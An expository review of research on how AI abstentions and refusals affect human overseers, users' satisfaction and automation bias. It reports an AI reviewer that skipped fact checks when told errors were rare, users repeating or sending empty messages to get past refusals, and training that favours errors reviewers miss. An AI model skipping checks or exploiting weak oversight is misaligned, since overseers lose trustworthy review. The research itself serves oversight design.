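When people were told that the AI had declined, they made better decisions in the wildlife experiment but missed more treatments in the clinical one. The most obvious difference between the experiments is how much the AI withheld. The wildlife task had only one question per photograph, so participants had no AI judgement when the AI declined. Clinicians usually still saw two scores, with a third missing. The visible scores could draw attention away from the missing one, or make its absence look like a negative result.

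The participants also saw the notice at different times. In the wildlife experiment, people saw it with the picture, when they could still decide to look carefully. The clinicians had already read the case when they learned that the AI had deferred. They rated the cases with withheld scores as slightly more difficult than the ones they handled alone, so they too may have taken the notice as a sign of difficulty. But many had probably formed an opinion by then, and looking again meant rereading the patient's history and test results.

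Expertise is a less convincing explanation, although a layperson might benefit more from a hint to concentrate than a professional, who is presumably concentrating already. The two wildlife experts also benefited from the notice, and missed treatments rose by similar amounts among physicians and among the physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have less training.

The results may disagree partly because the studies measured them differently. Jabbour and colleagues compared declined cases with work done before the AI appeared, while Bondi and colleagues compared them with pictures shown without a message during a session that had many AI messages. Bondi and colleagues also reported overall accuracy without separating missed animals from false sightings, so their participants might have missed more animals and still improved overall by having fewer false sightings.

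An overseer's situation could resemble either experiment, depending on the display. If the assistant presents claims one at a time, a declined claim resembles a declined photograph. A page of the report with eight claims marked "supported" and two left blank resembles the clinicians' screen. Suppose 20 of the 200 declined claims lack support. An overseer would miss 6 of them at the clinicians' unaided rate, and 8 if they reacted to declines as the clinicians did. Putting the declined claims in a separate list, which the overseer works through before seeing the other verdicts, would make the task more like judging the photographs, but neither experiment tested such a display.

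### Cancers that the software did not mark

Breast screening shows what can happen when people take the absence of a warning as an all-clear. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, that may show cancer. It can't decline to judge an image. The reader sees no marks whether the software correctly found nothing suspicious or missed a cancer.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 professional readers mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The detection software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either marking nothing or marking only the wrong places. All the readers had used the same software in an earlier trial, where it missed only about three cancers in ten. The researchers tried to keep the new set similar to the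 earlier ones so that readers would not notice the change.

The readers recognised only 52% of the cancers, fewer than the researchers expected, and did especially badly on those that the software had not marked. To check whether these cancers were simply hard to see, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same images to 19 other readers without the software. They found significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for the cancers on which the software had failed. The first group had been told to examine the images in their usual way before looking at the software's marks, but this evidently did not keep the software from worsening their results.

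Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers' qualifications make it less likely that the lack of random assignment explains the result. The group with the software did worse even though 12 of its 20 readers were radiologists, the most highly qualified readers, compared with 6 of the 19 in the group without it.

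Their readers also had a good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring. The software put at least one mark on 73% of the healthy cases in the set, so an image with no marks stood out. Trusting an unmarked image would have been reasonable more often in the earlier trial. This is the same problem as trusting a silent alarm after it has become worse at detecting faults.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) reports a gain in detection that only appears to contradict this study. In it, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers, with and without similar software. Their detection rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% with the software, even though it marked only 16 of the cancers. They also recalled more healthy women for further tests, 23.9% instead of 16.9%. The software made them more ready to suspect cancer, but their d′, a signal detection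 measure of how well they told cancer from healthy tissue, hardly changed, at about 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it. An overall gain of this kind can also hide losses on the cancers that the software leaves unmarked.

An open decline may have some of the same effect as silence, even though it avoids the ambiguity of an unmarked mammogram. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment saw an explicit notice of the decline and still missed more treatments.

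### Whether long use of AI lowers unaided accuracy

These experiments lasted less than a day for each person. Over months of use, people's unaided accuracy might fall because they get less practice or develop habits that work only with the AI. If so, a developer who estimated that accuracy before introducing the assistant would have an estimate that is too high.

The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can draw a box around suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations without AI from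 the three months before its introduction with examinations on "off" days in the three months after. In the second period, doctors used the AI for about half of their colonoscopies. The off days therefore resembled cases an assistant declines, except that the AI was off because of the date and not because the case was difficult.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in the two periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination.

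Since the study compared two periods, anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Osmani also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

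A change in habit and a loss of skill would look the same in these data. A doctor used to waiting for a box might scan the screen less widely on days when no box will appear, while still having the skill to find adenomas. This would be a loss for patients, but the doctor could reverse it quickly.

A Norwegian trial tested whether a loss of skill persists. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more.

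| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary and tied to using AI on other patients during the same period. The doctors in their own study had stopped using AI altogether by the third phase. This fits the idea of a change in habits.

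The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish results suggest that the loss was in detecting less advanced growths, many of which may be small, and the Norwegian team did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial could also have missed a moderate loss, since its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors would normally have improved over two years of practice, which may have hidden some loss of skill.

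There is other evidence against a general loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the clinic introduced AI, though practice could again have hidden a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better working independently than those who had trained without it, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

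The Polish result matters for overseers even if the doctors lost no skill. Like those doctors, who had days without AI between days with it, overseers decide declined claims on their own while using the assistant for everything else. A developer who wants to know how well overseers decide these claims therefore has to measure it during normal use, on the claims the assistant actually declines. Testing the same people before they start using the assistant, or after they stop, could miss the effect entirely.

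## Dissatisfaction, switching and disuse

In all the experiments on declined cases, participants kept working with the AI because the researchers or the clinic decided when it was on. Most people who use an assistant can choose when to use it, and someone who gets too many declines may stop asking.

People can also react in milder ways than leaving. They may dislike a decline without thinking worse of the assistant, rate the whole assistant lower, or follow less of the advice it does give. Of these reactions, only leaving and following less advice change how many claims an overseer gets right.

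### How much people dislike a decline

Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. An AI appeared to type a response to each question, though the researchers had prepared them all in advance. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. They were in five groups, which differed in how often the AI declined to answer and whether it gave a reason.

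| Group | Declines | True answers | False answers | Average satisfaction with declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declines | 0 | 9 | 9 | – |
| Rare, no reason given | 2 (11%) | 8 | 8 | 1.23 |
| Rare, reason given | 2 (11%) | 8 | 8 | 1.91 |
| Frequent, no reason given | 4 (22%) | 7 | 7 | 1.24 |
| Frequent, reason given | 4 (22%) | 7 | 7 | 1.41 |

In all four groups that saw declines, people were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with declines. Satisfaction was about 0.75 points higher for true answers than for false ones, and roughly 1.6 points higher for false answers than for declines.

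Participants also rated false answers as less accurate than true ones (the reported averages imply about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9), so Nahar and colleagues conclude that people value getting a definite answer for its own sake. But participants apparently thought many of the false answers were at least partly right, and nothing in the experiment corrected them, so the result doesn't mean that they preferred answers they knew to be false.

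This is still a problem for developers who train models on users' ratings, because a model will learn to guess if people rate a plausible wrong answer higher than an honest decline.

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare declines from 1.23 to 1.91, a clear improvement but still a low score. With frequent declines, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance. The reasons did not make the AI seem more confident in its decision to decline, so perceived confidence can't explain why they helped. The study used only two reasons, too little relevant information and conflicting information. The rare group saw each once and the frequent group saw each twice, so the frequent group may have come to read them as stock phrases. Neither reason told people what to do next. A message that names the specific problem, such as an unreadable file or two possible sales figures, might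 work better when declines are frequent, but Nahar and colleagues did not test one.

People were about as satisfied with the answers they got whether or not the AI declined other questions. Averaged over all 18 responses, satisfaction was 3.38 in the group without declines and 3.21 in the group with rare, explained ones. Replacing two answers rated 3.38 with two declines rated 1.91 would lower the average by 0.16 points, which is the difference the researchers found. By the same arithmetic, four unexplained declines would lower it by about half a point.

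### Ratings of the whole assistant

After the last question, participants rated the AI on 13 items, including whether it was likable, competent and useful and whether they intended to use it in future. The five groups did not differ measurably in their average rating, in how accurate they thought the answers it gave were, or in how confident it seemed in them.

Nahar and colleagues infer that people do not take declining as a sign that an AI is selective about when to answer. Their experiment can't show whether people would notice if declining made the remaining answers more accurate, because half of the answers given were false in every group. Each pair of declines replaced one true answer and one false one, as if the AI's confidence scores carried no information, so anyone who thought the remaining answers were more reliable would have been wrong. In the overseer's batch, by contrast, declining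 200 claims raises the accuracy of the remaining verdicts from 90% to 95%.

Although the average was stable, responses varied with people's need for cognitive closure, meaning their desire for definite answers and dislike of uncertainty. Participants well above average on this trait (by one standard deviation) rated the AI that never declined 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, rating true answers only 0.72 points more accurate, compared with 0.93 among people well below average. A developer who removed declines to please these users would expose them to more errors, which they are less likely than others to spot.

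Ratings also held steady at a higher abstention rate. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear, and software suggested the right label for all of them. The other ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". For these, the software suggested the right label to one group and the wrong label to another, and declined to suggest a label to the third, which therefore saw it decline on 33% of all phrases.

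| What the software did with ambiguous phrases | People's accuracy on them | Rated performance (of 7) | Rated competence (of 7) | Rated trustworthiness (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested the right label | 76% | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| Declined | 69% | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Suggested the wrong label | 42% | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

The differences in ratings were all small enough to be due to chance. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that declining doesn't damage a system's credibility, but the ratings are a poor test of this because they also didn't fall measurably when the software gave wrong labels for a third of the phrases. Participants never learned which labels were right, so they had little basis for judging the software.

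The study also tested declining under favourable conditions. Papenmeier and colleagues told participants in advance that the software would not reach a decision on some phrases, and it declined only on phrases that most people would find unclear. They left declines on clear phrases, which people could recognise as needless, for a later study.

The accuracy figures support declining more strongly than the ratings do. Compared with a decline, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points, while a right one raised it by only 7, a gain that could have been due to chance. Assuming people reacted the same way to a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, showing suggestions would be better than declining only if at least 79% were right. The overseer's withheld verdicts are right 70% of the time, which is below that threshold but above the break-even point of about 63% in the wildlife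 experiment. Many participants were also unaware of the influence. In the group that saw wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggestions had not affected their decisions.

### Whether people take the assistant's later advice

Ratings don't show what people do with an assistant's advice after it declines to answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 people making eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message, and then kept or changed their choice. They never found out whether they had chosen well.

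The AI gave one group advice on all eight tasks. It showed the other group "No advice available" on two randomly chosen tasks from the third to the sixth. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. On the last two tasks, the AI recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to it.

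| | AI always advised | AI declined twice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| All participants (calculated) | about 64% | about 64% |

The "experts" were the participants, about a quarter of the total, who rated their own financial skills highest. After the declines, they accepted more advice, while everyone else accepted slightly less. The drop among the others isn't statistically significant by itself, so it may not be real, but the difference between the two groups' reactions is significant. A company that tested the declining AI on all its users without separating these groups would have seen no effect.

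Confidence mattered more than ability. Wolczynski and colleagues found no such difference when they sorted people by how often their first choices were good. The difference by confidence grew as they raised the threshold for counting someone as an expert, though the top group shrank to about 30 people. The difference was not significant at thresholds lower than the one they used.

The declines seem to have prevented a fall in experts' acceptance of advice rather than caused a rise. On tasks where an expert's first choice was poor, the two groups of experts accepted advice at similar rates before the first decline, 61% with the declining AI and 57% with the AI that always advised. Afterwards, the rates were 67% and 41% respectively. The groups had read different instructions from the start, so the early similarity suggests that the instructions alone did not cause the later gap. These figures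 come from only 182 decisions.

#### The burden of weighing advice

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to the effort of weighing advice. Confident people form their own view and then have to decide whether each AI recommendation is a good enough reason to change their minds, so a decline saves them work. Less confident people find the task itself hard, so a decline only takes away help they wanted.

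Their questionnaire partly supports this. On a five-point scale of mental burden, self-rated experts averaged 2.64 when the AI always advised and 2.14 when it declined twice. Everyone else averaged 2.81 in both groups. People who reported a lower burden also accepted more advice.

But the relief explains only a small part of the change. The researchers estimate that it raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, about a seventh of the 15-point difference. They also report that declining had almost no effect on acceptance once they accounted for burden, but their model assumed that this remaining effect was the same for experts and everyone else. Because the two groups had moved in opposite directions, an average across them would be close to zero even if declining still affected each group.

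Another weakness is that participants reported their burden after the last task, so their decisions could have affected the burden they reported, rather than the reverse. Someone who has just agreed with the AI may remember the work as easier than someone who has just overruled it.

#### The extra contrary advice

The two groups differed in more than whether the AI declined to answer. On the two tasks where one group got no advice, the AI told the other group to switch to a different good option, even if they had already chosen well. Over the first six tasks, the AI therefore disagreed with participants who always got advice 3.05 times on average, compared with 1.02 times for participants in the other group. Confident people who are repeatedly told to change a sound decision might well stop listening. In that case, the experiment would show the harm done by unhelpful advice and little about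 the effect of declining.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested this objection within the group that always got advice. Among its 55 experts, those who had encountered more disagreement did not accept less advice later. Acceptance fell further among those with three disagreements or fewer (from 57% to 38%) than among those with more (from 57% to 46%). The main result also held when the researchers adjusted for the number of disagreements.

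This reply only partly answers the objection. Everyone in that group had at least two disagreements, so the comparison is only between people who had fewer and people who had more. The number beyond two depended mostly on how often a person's own choices were poor, and people who choose poorly may have other reasons to accept advice. The estimate is also so imprecise that two extra disagreements could account for the whole difference among experts. A third group, whose AI confirmed good choices on those two tasks, would have settled the question.

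The comparison is still realistic in one respect, since a well-designed assistant would withhold advice to swap one good option for another. The study suggests that confident users may listen more to an assistant that does so. Their confidence in the AI's recommendations did not rise, so its rarity apparently didn't make the advice seem more valuable to them. This agrees with Nahar and colleagues' finding on the perceived accuracy of answers.

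#### What the change would mean for an overseer

Changes in acceptance matter only when the overseer and the assistant disagree. Suppose an overseer judges the 800 answered claims before seeing the assistant's verdicts and gets 90% right, while the assistant gets 95% right. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 112 claims, and the assistant will be right on 76 of them.

An overseer who switched on a random half of those 112 claims would correct 38 mistakes and introduce 18, for a gain of 20. Raising the switching rate from 38.2% to 53.3%, as happened with the self-rated experts, would add about six correct decisions. Lowering it from 73.4% to 68.1% would remove about two. The effect would be larger if the extra switches came mainly when the overseer was wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues found some sign of this among the experts, whose final choices also improved relative to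 everyone else's. They treat these analyses as exploratory.

### Why policy refusals may provoke stronger reactions

Much of the research on how people feel about an AI that won't answer concerns policy refusals, which can imply that the user asked for something wrong. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by whether the model gave no reason, said it lacked the ability, cited its own rules, or called the request unethical. Most of the models relied on ethical reasons, which Li and colleagues say puts the blame on the user. An abstention is closest to a refusal for lack of ability, where the shortcoming is the assistant's.

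People seem to react to this difference. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses to the same prompt. Refusals on ethical grounds won far less often than refusals for technical reasons or lack of information. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) gives the win rate of ethical refusals as 8%, compared with 36% for ordinary answers. However, Pasch did not adjust for differences between prompts, and the prompts that draw ethical refusals are unusual. Voters also saw the other model's response, which often makes a refusal look worse than it would alone.

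The wording of a refusal also affects how people react to it. According to Li and colleagues, Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than ones that gave information or pointed to something else. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Some responses refused flatly, some explained the refusal, and some complied partly, by giving general information without the details needed to act on it. Flat refusals did worst on all seven measures. Explaining the refusal closed between a sixth and just over half of the gap between flat refusal and full compliance, depending on the measure. Partial compliance did better still, reducing negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual reason for asking hardly affected the ratings.

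An assistant that can't decide whether a claim is supported can still do something roughly like partial compliance by showing the two passages that seem to conflict. This gives the overseer something useful without a verdict that is probably too unreliable to state. Zheng and colleagues' result suggests that people would prefer this to a bare decline, but their participants were judging responses to sensitive requests, where most people may have wanted only general information.

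Policy refusals are probably also much rarer in ordinary use than the declines in these experiments. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, and the models refused 1.2% to 3.9% of the time. Someone who gets one refusal in 50 requests may treat it as an oddity. Declines on 11%, 22% or 33% of questions are hard to overlook, yet ratings of the whole system hardly changed in the two experiments that used those rates.

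### Rephrasing, switching and leaving

Nahar, Papenmeier, Wolczynski and their colleagues all paid people to finish a fixed set of tasks. Participants couldn't switch to another assistant, so their behaviour can't show how many declines people tolerate before they leave. Researchers need records of people using assistants for their own purposes to measure that.

The main difficulty with such records is that people who get refusals differ from people who don't. Kireyev addressed this by using the fact that language models generate text partly at random. A model may refuse one user's request and fulfil an almost identical request from someone else, so whether a given user gets a refusal is close to random. Kireyev studied two large public collections of conversations, limited to requests that a moderation tool had marked as at least slightly risky, so most of the refusals were policy refusals.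 Kireyev then measured whether the user sent another message after the first response.

Thirteen combinations of model and data set gave reasonably precise estimates. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 points, and smaller for the next two versions, at 13.4 and 9.8 points. The drop could also differ between groups of users of the same model. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 points in a sample with more risky requests.

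Simple comparisons would have exaggerated the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to have short conversations anyway. For Koala-13B, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the difference was only 3 points and could have been due to chance.

A user who stops sending messages may not have abandoned the service. The first response may have answered the question, or the user may give up on one request and come back with another an hour later. Kireyev measured only behavior within a conversation, and many users of these services were enthusiasts trying out models. The measure can also miss frustration, because an angry user who tries again counts as staying.

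In one data set, 78% of GPT-3.5 Turbo users who wrote something after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Many others sent an empty message, which made the model respond again and sometimes got them what they had asked for. A refusal did not make these users less likely to continue, apparently because many saw it as an obstacle.

The same habit could undermine an abstention threshold. An overseer who rewords a declined claim until the assistant gives a verdict may get one that the threshold was meant to withhold. Rewording is useful if it supplies a missing fact, such as which year a sales figure refers to. If it changes only the phrasing, the new verdict may be no more reliable than the one withheld, but the overseer will see it as an ordinary answer. A system could guard against this by recognising a repeated claim and showing the earlier decline beside the new verdict.

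There is less evidence on switching to another assistant. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), people who used chatbots for mental health support described how they reacted to refusals. One moved from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which "could guide me somehow". Another was angry at first but came to accept that the chatbot had a reason to stop. A third preferred the companion app Replika's apology that it was still learning to talk about the topic, because this did not blame the user. Tang and colleagues interviewed only six users, so these accounts show possible reactions but not how common they are. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes between pairs of models to estimate how refusals would affect each model's market share. However, these votes may not predict whether people would leave an assistant, because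 voting takes one click and leaving may mean giving up a subscription, saved work and familiar habits.

The field evidence closest to abstention comes from Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues' (2020) study of a bank's chatbot that often failed to understand its customers. According to Kireyev's summary, about 45% of the customers who abandoned the chatbot for good did so after a single failure, and 90% did so after three or fewer. These figures describe only the customers who left, so they don't show how likely a failure is to drive a customer away. For example, if 1,000 customers met a failure and 20 of them left for good, nine of them after the first failure, the share would still be 45%. Estimating the risk from each failure would also require counting the customers who met one and stayed.

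Assistants that always answer lose users too. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a study by Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments found it laborious to reconcile the AI's opinions with their own and stopped taking them into account. If the effort was why they stopped, a tool that gave fewer opinions might have kept some of them. Studies that count the people who leave after a decline therefore need to compare that count with the number who would have left an assistant that never declines.

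An overseer whose employer requires the assistant can't stop using it, but can disregard its verdicts, as the radiologists did. Disregarding them all would lower accuracy far more than accepting them slightly less often. In the example with 112 disagreements, an overseer who sides with the assistant in 73.4% of them gets about 749 of the 800 answered claims right, compared with about 747 at 68.1% and 720 for an overseer who ignores every verdict.

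## Automation bias in the answers that are still given

When overseers side with the assistant more often, they correct more of their own mistakes but also risk accepting more of its errors. Declining may add to this risk. The assistant withholds the verdicts most likely to be wrong, so the remaining errors are rarer and are ones it was confident about. People who seldom find an error may check less closely and so miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

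When the assistant declines some claims, an overseer can miss a larger share of its errors but fewer errors in total. Suppose the overseer never overrules a right verdict, and catches half of the errors when the assistant answers all 1,000 claims but only 30% when it declines 200 of them.

| | Always answers | Declines 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts given | 100 | 40 |
| Share the overseer catches | 50% | 30% |
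| Wrong verdicts that pass | 50 | 28 |

The share of errors that pass has risen from 50% to 70%, but the number has fallen from 50 to 28 because there are now 40 errors instead of 100. Even if the overseer stopped checking altogether, only 40 would pass. The number falls whenever the share rises by a factor of less than 2.5 (100 divided by 40). Very careful overseers can relax less before more errors pass than before. One who used to catch 80% of the errors let 20 through, and now has to catch at least half of the 40 to do as well.

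These figures leave out the 200 declined claims. Withholding a wrong verdict on one of those claims helps only if the overseer then decides correctly. An overseer who is right on 80% of them makes 40 mistakes, so the whole batch has 68 wrong decisions instead of 50. Reduced checking accounts for 8 of the 18 extra mistakes. The other 10 occur because the overseer judges the declined claims less accurately without a verdict to check.

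### When it makes sense to check less

Checking less is not always a mistake. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who checks AI drafts and wants to lose as little time as possible, including the time it takes to undo errors that get through. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, κ the average time it takes to find one, and L the extra time lost if an error passes instead of being caught. After t minutes of checking, the chance that an error is there and still unfound is

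q × e^(−t/κ).

Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while this chance is above κ/L. The best checking time is therefore κ × ln(qL/κ), or zero if q is below κ/L.

The person therefore stops checking at the same remaining risk, however good the AI is. With a better AI, the person spends less time checking but misses just as many errors per draft, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. For the overseer's batch, suppose finding an error takes one minute on average and a missed error takes up an extra 50 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 2% of verdicts are wrong.

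| | Always answers | Declines 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among verdicts | 10% | 5% |
| Best checking time per verdict | 1.6 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Total checking time | 27 hours | 12 hours |
| Wrong verdicts that pass | 20 of 100 | 16 of 40 |

The share of errors that get past this overseer doubles, from 20% to 40%, although the overseer has done nothing wrong. The time saved is more than four minutes per declined claim.

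The harm comes from trusting the assistant more than it deserves. In the model, an overseer who believes the error rate is half its true value lets through twice as many errors as one who knows the true rate, or 32 of the 40 instead of 16.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each. Its instructions gave the cost of looking up a figure and of missing an error. In one test, 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this rate, it caught every error. When its instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs kept a wrong figure. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so errors passed only because it did not look up those lines. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% rate as unverified didn't help. In 26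 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

This was a single AI model following costs written into its prompt, and people may behave differently. There is little direct evidence of how much people check AI output. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, while few directly measured doubt or checking. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom reported that they check AI output, but such reports don't show how often or how well they do it.

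In one experiment, reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people trusted highly reliable automation more, decided faster with it and accepted more of its correct advice than they did with less reliable automation. But they rejected its wrong advice just as often.

### Rare errors

The best evidence that people miss rare problems comes from visual search. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for targets in images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for trained radiologists and airport screeners, and for drivers watching for hazards.

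People may miss rare targets because they become more willing to answer "not there", or because they stop paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation with an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images.

The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Adding more reviewers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that pooling several people's answers does not remove the misses as it would random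 noise.

The overseer faces a much smaller change than the one Wolfe and colleagues tested. Wrong verdicts fall from one in ten to one in twenty, and people already miss many targets when only one case in ten contains one. Overseers may therefore miss many of the errors from both assistants, and only a slightly larger share from the one that declines.

Declining can make the assistant's errors rarer, but it can also make the conditions a reviewer is looking for rarer among the cases the assistant still answers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for deciding which cases an AI should hand to a person. On a set of chest X-rays in which collapsed lungs were rare, the methods handed over about a tenth of all the scans but 38% to 48% of those showing collapsed lungs. Collapsed lungs were therefore about 30% to 40% rarer among the scans the AI still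 judged than in the full set, and a radiologist reviewing those scans would have even less reason to expect one.

#### Misses and false alarms

If people miss more errors because they have become less inclined to object, they should also overrule fewer correct answers. *EduPanel* (2026) provides realistic figures for an example. Experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a d′ of about 1.13.

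Suppose an overseer with this ability at first overrules every verdict they disagree with, then grows more reluctant until they overrule only 5% of correct verdicts. With the same d′, they would now catch about 30% of the errors.

| | Readier to object | More reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts caught | 18 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Right verdicts overruled | 76 of 760 | 38 of 760 |
| Wrong decisions on the 800 claims | 98 | 66 |

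The reluctant overseer misses more errors but makes a third fewer wrong decisions overall. This would be an improvement if missing an error and overruling a right verdict did equal harm. If missing an error is ten times as bad, the reluctant overseer does slightly more harm, with a weighted total of about 317 compared with 300. A drop in attention is worse because it lowers d′, so the overseer misses more errors without overruling fewer right verdicts.

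#### An experiment with the opposite result

Pesenti's team also found that people can get worse at identifying one type of case when it dominates the mix. They asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies that an AI had handed over into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when these made up a tenth of the pictures, 72% when they made up half, and 62% when they made up nine tenths.

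Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix of answers and began to doubt themselves after giving the same one many times in a row, as students do when an exam seems to have too many Bs. In the lopsided groups, the longer the run had been, the more often people were wrong when they changed their answer. An overseer who has accepted 30 verdicts in a row might likewise overrule the next one because an error seems due. But sorting galaxies into two kinds differs from searching for a fault, and the explanation comes from exploratory analysis.

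### Errors the assistant is confident about

All 40 remaining errors have confidence scores above the threshold. This makes them harder for a person to catch only if whatever misled the assistant also misleads the reader. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives one reason this might happen. Training on human feedback rewards AI for producing research that looks right to human judges, so the errors left in it are likely to be ones that reviewers miss.

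The remaining errors could also be easier to catch, because the assistant declines many questions that people find hard too, as happened with the wildlife photographs. A confident error on a simple claim, such as a sales figure taken from the wrong row, may be obvious to anyone who opens the source.

But people may not open the source if nothing looks unusual. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4, a 2023 model, handled badly. As Lijo reports, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. They may have trusted the model too much or considered the exercise unimportant, and the published data don't show which.

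Even experts who read the output miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether the draft stated something false or left something out.

### What people infer from selectivity

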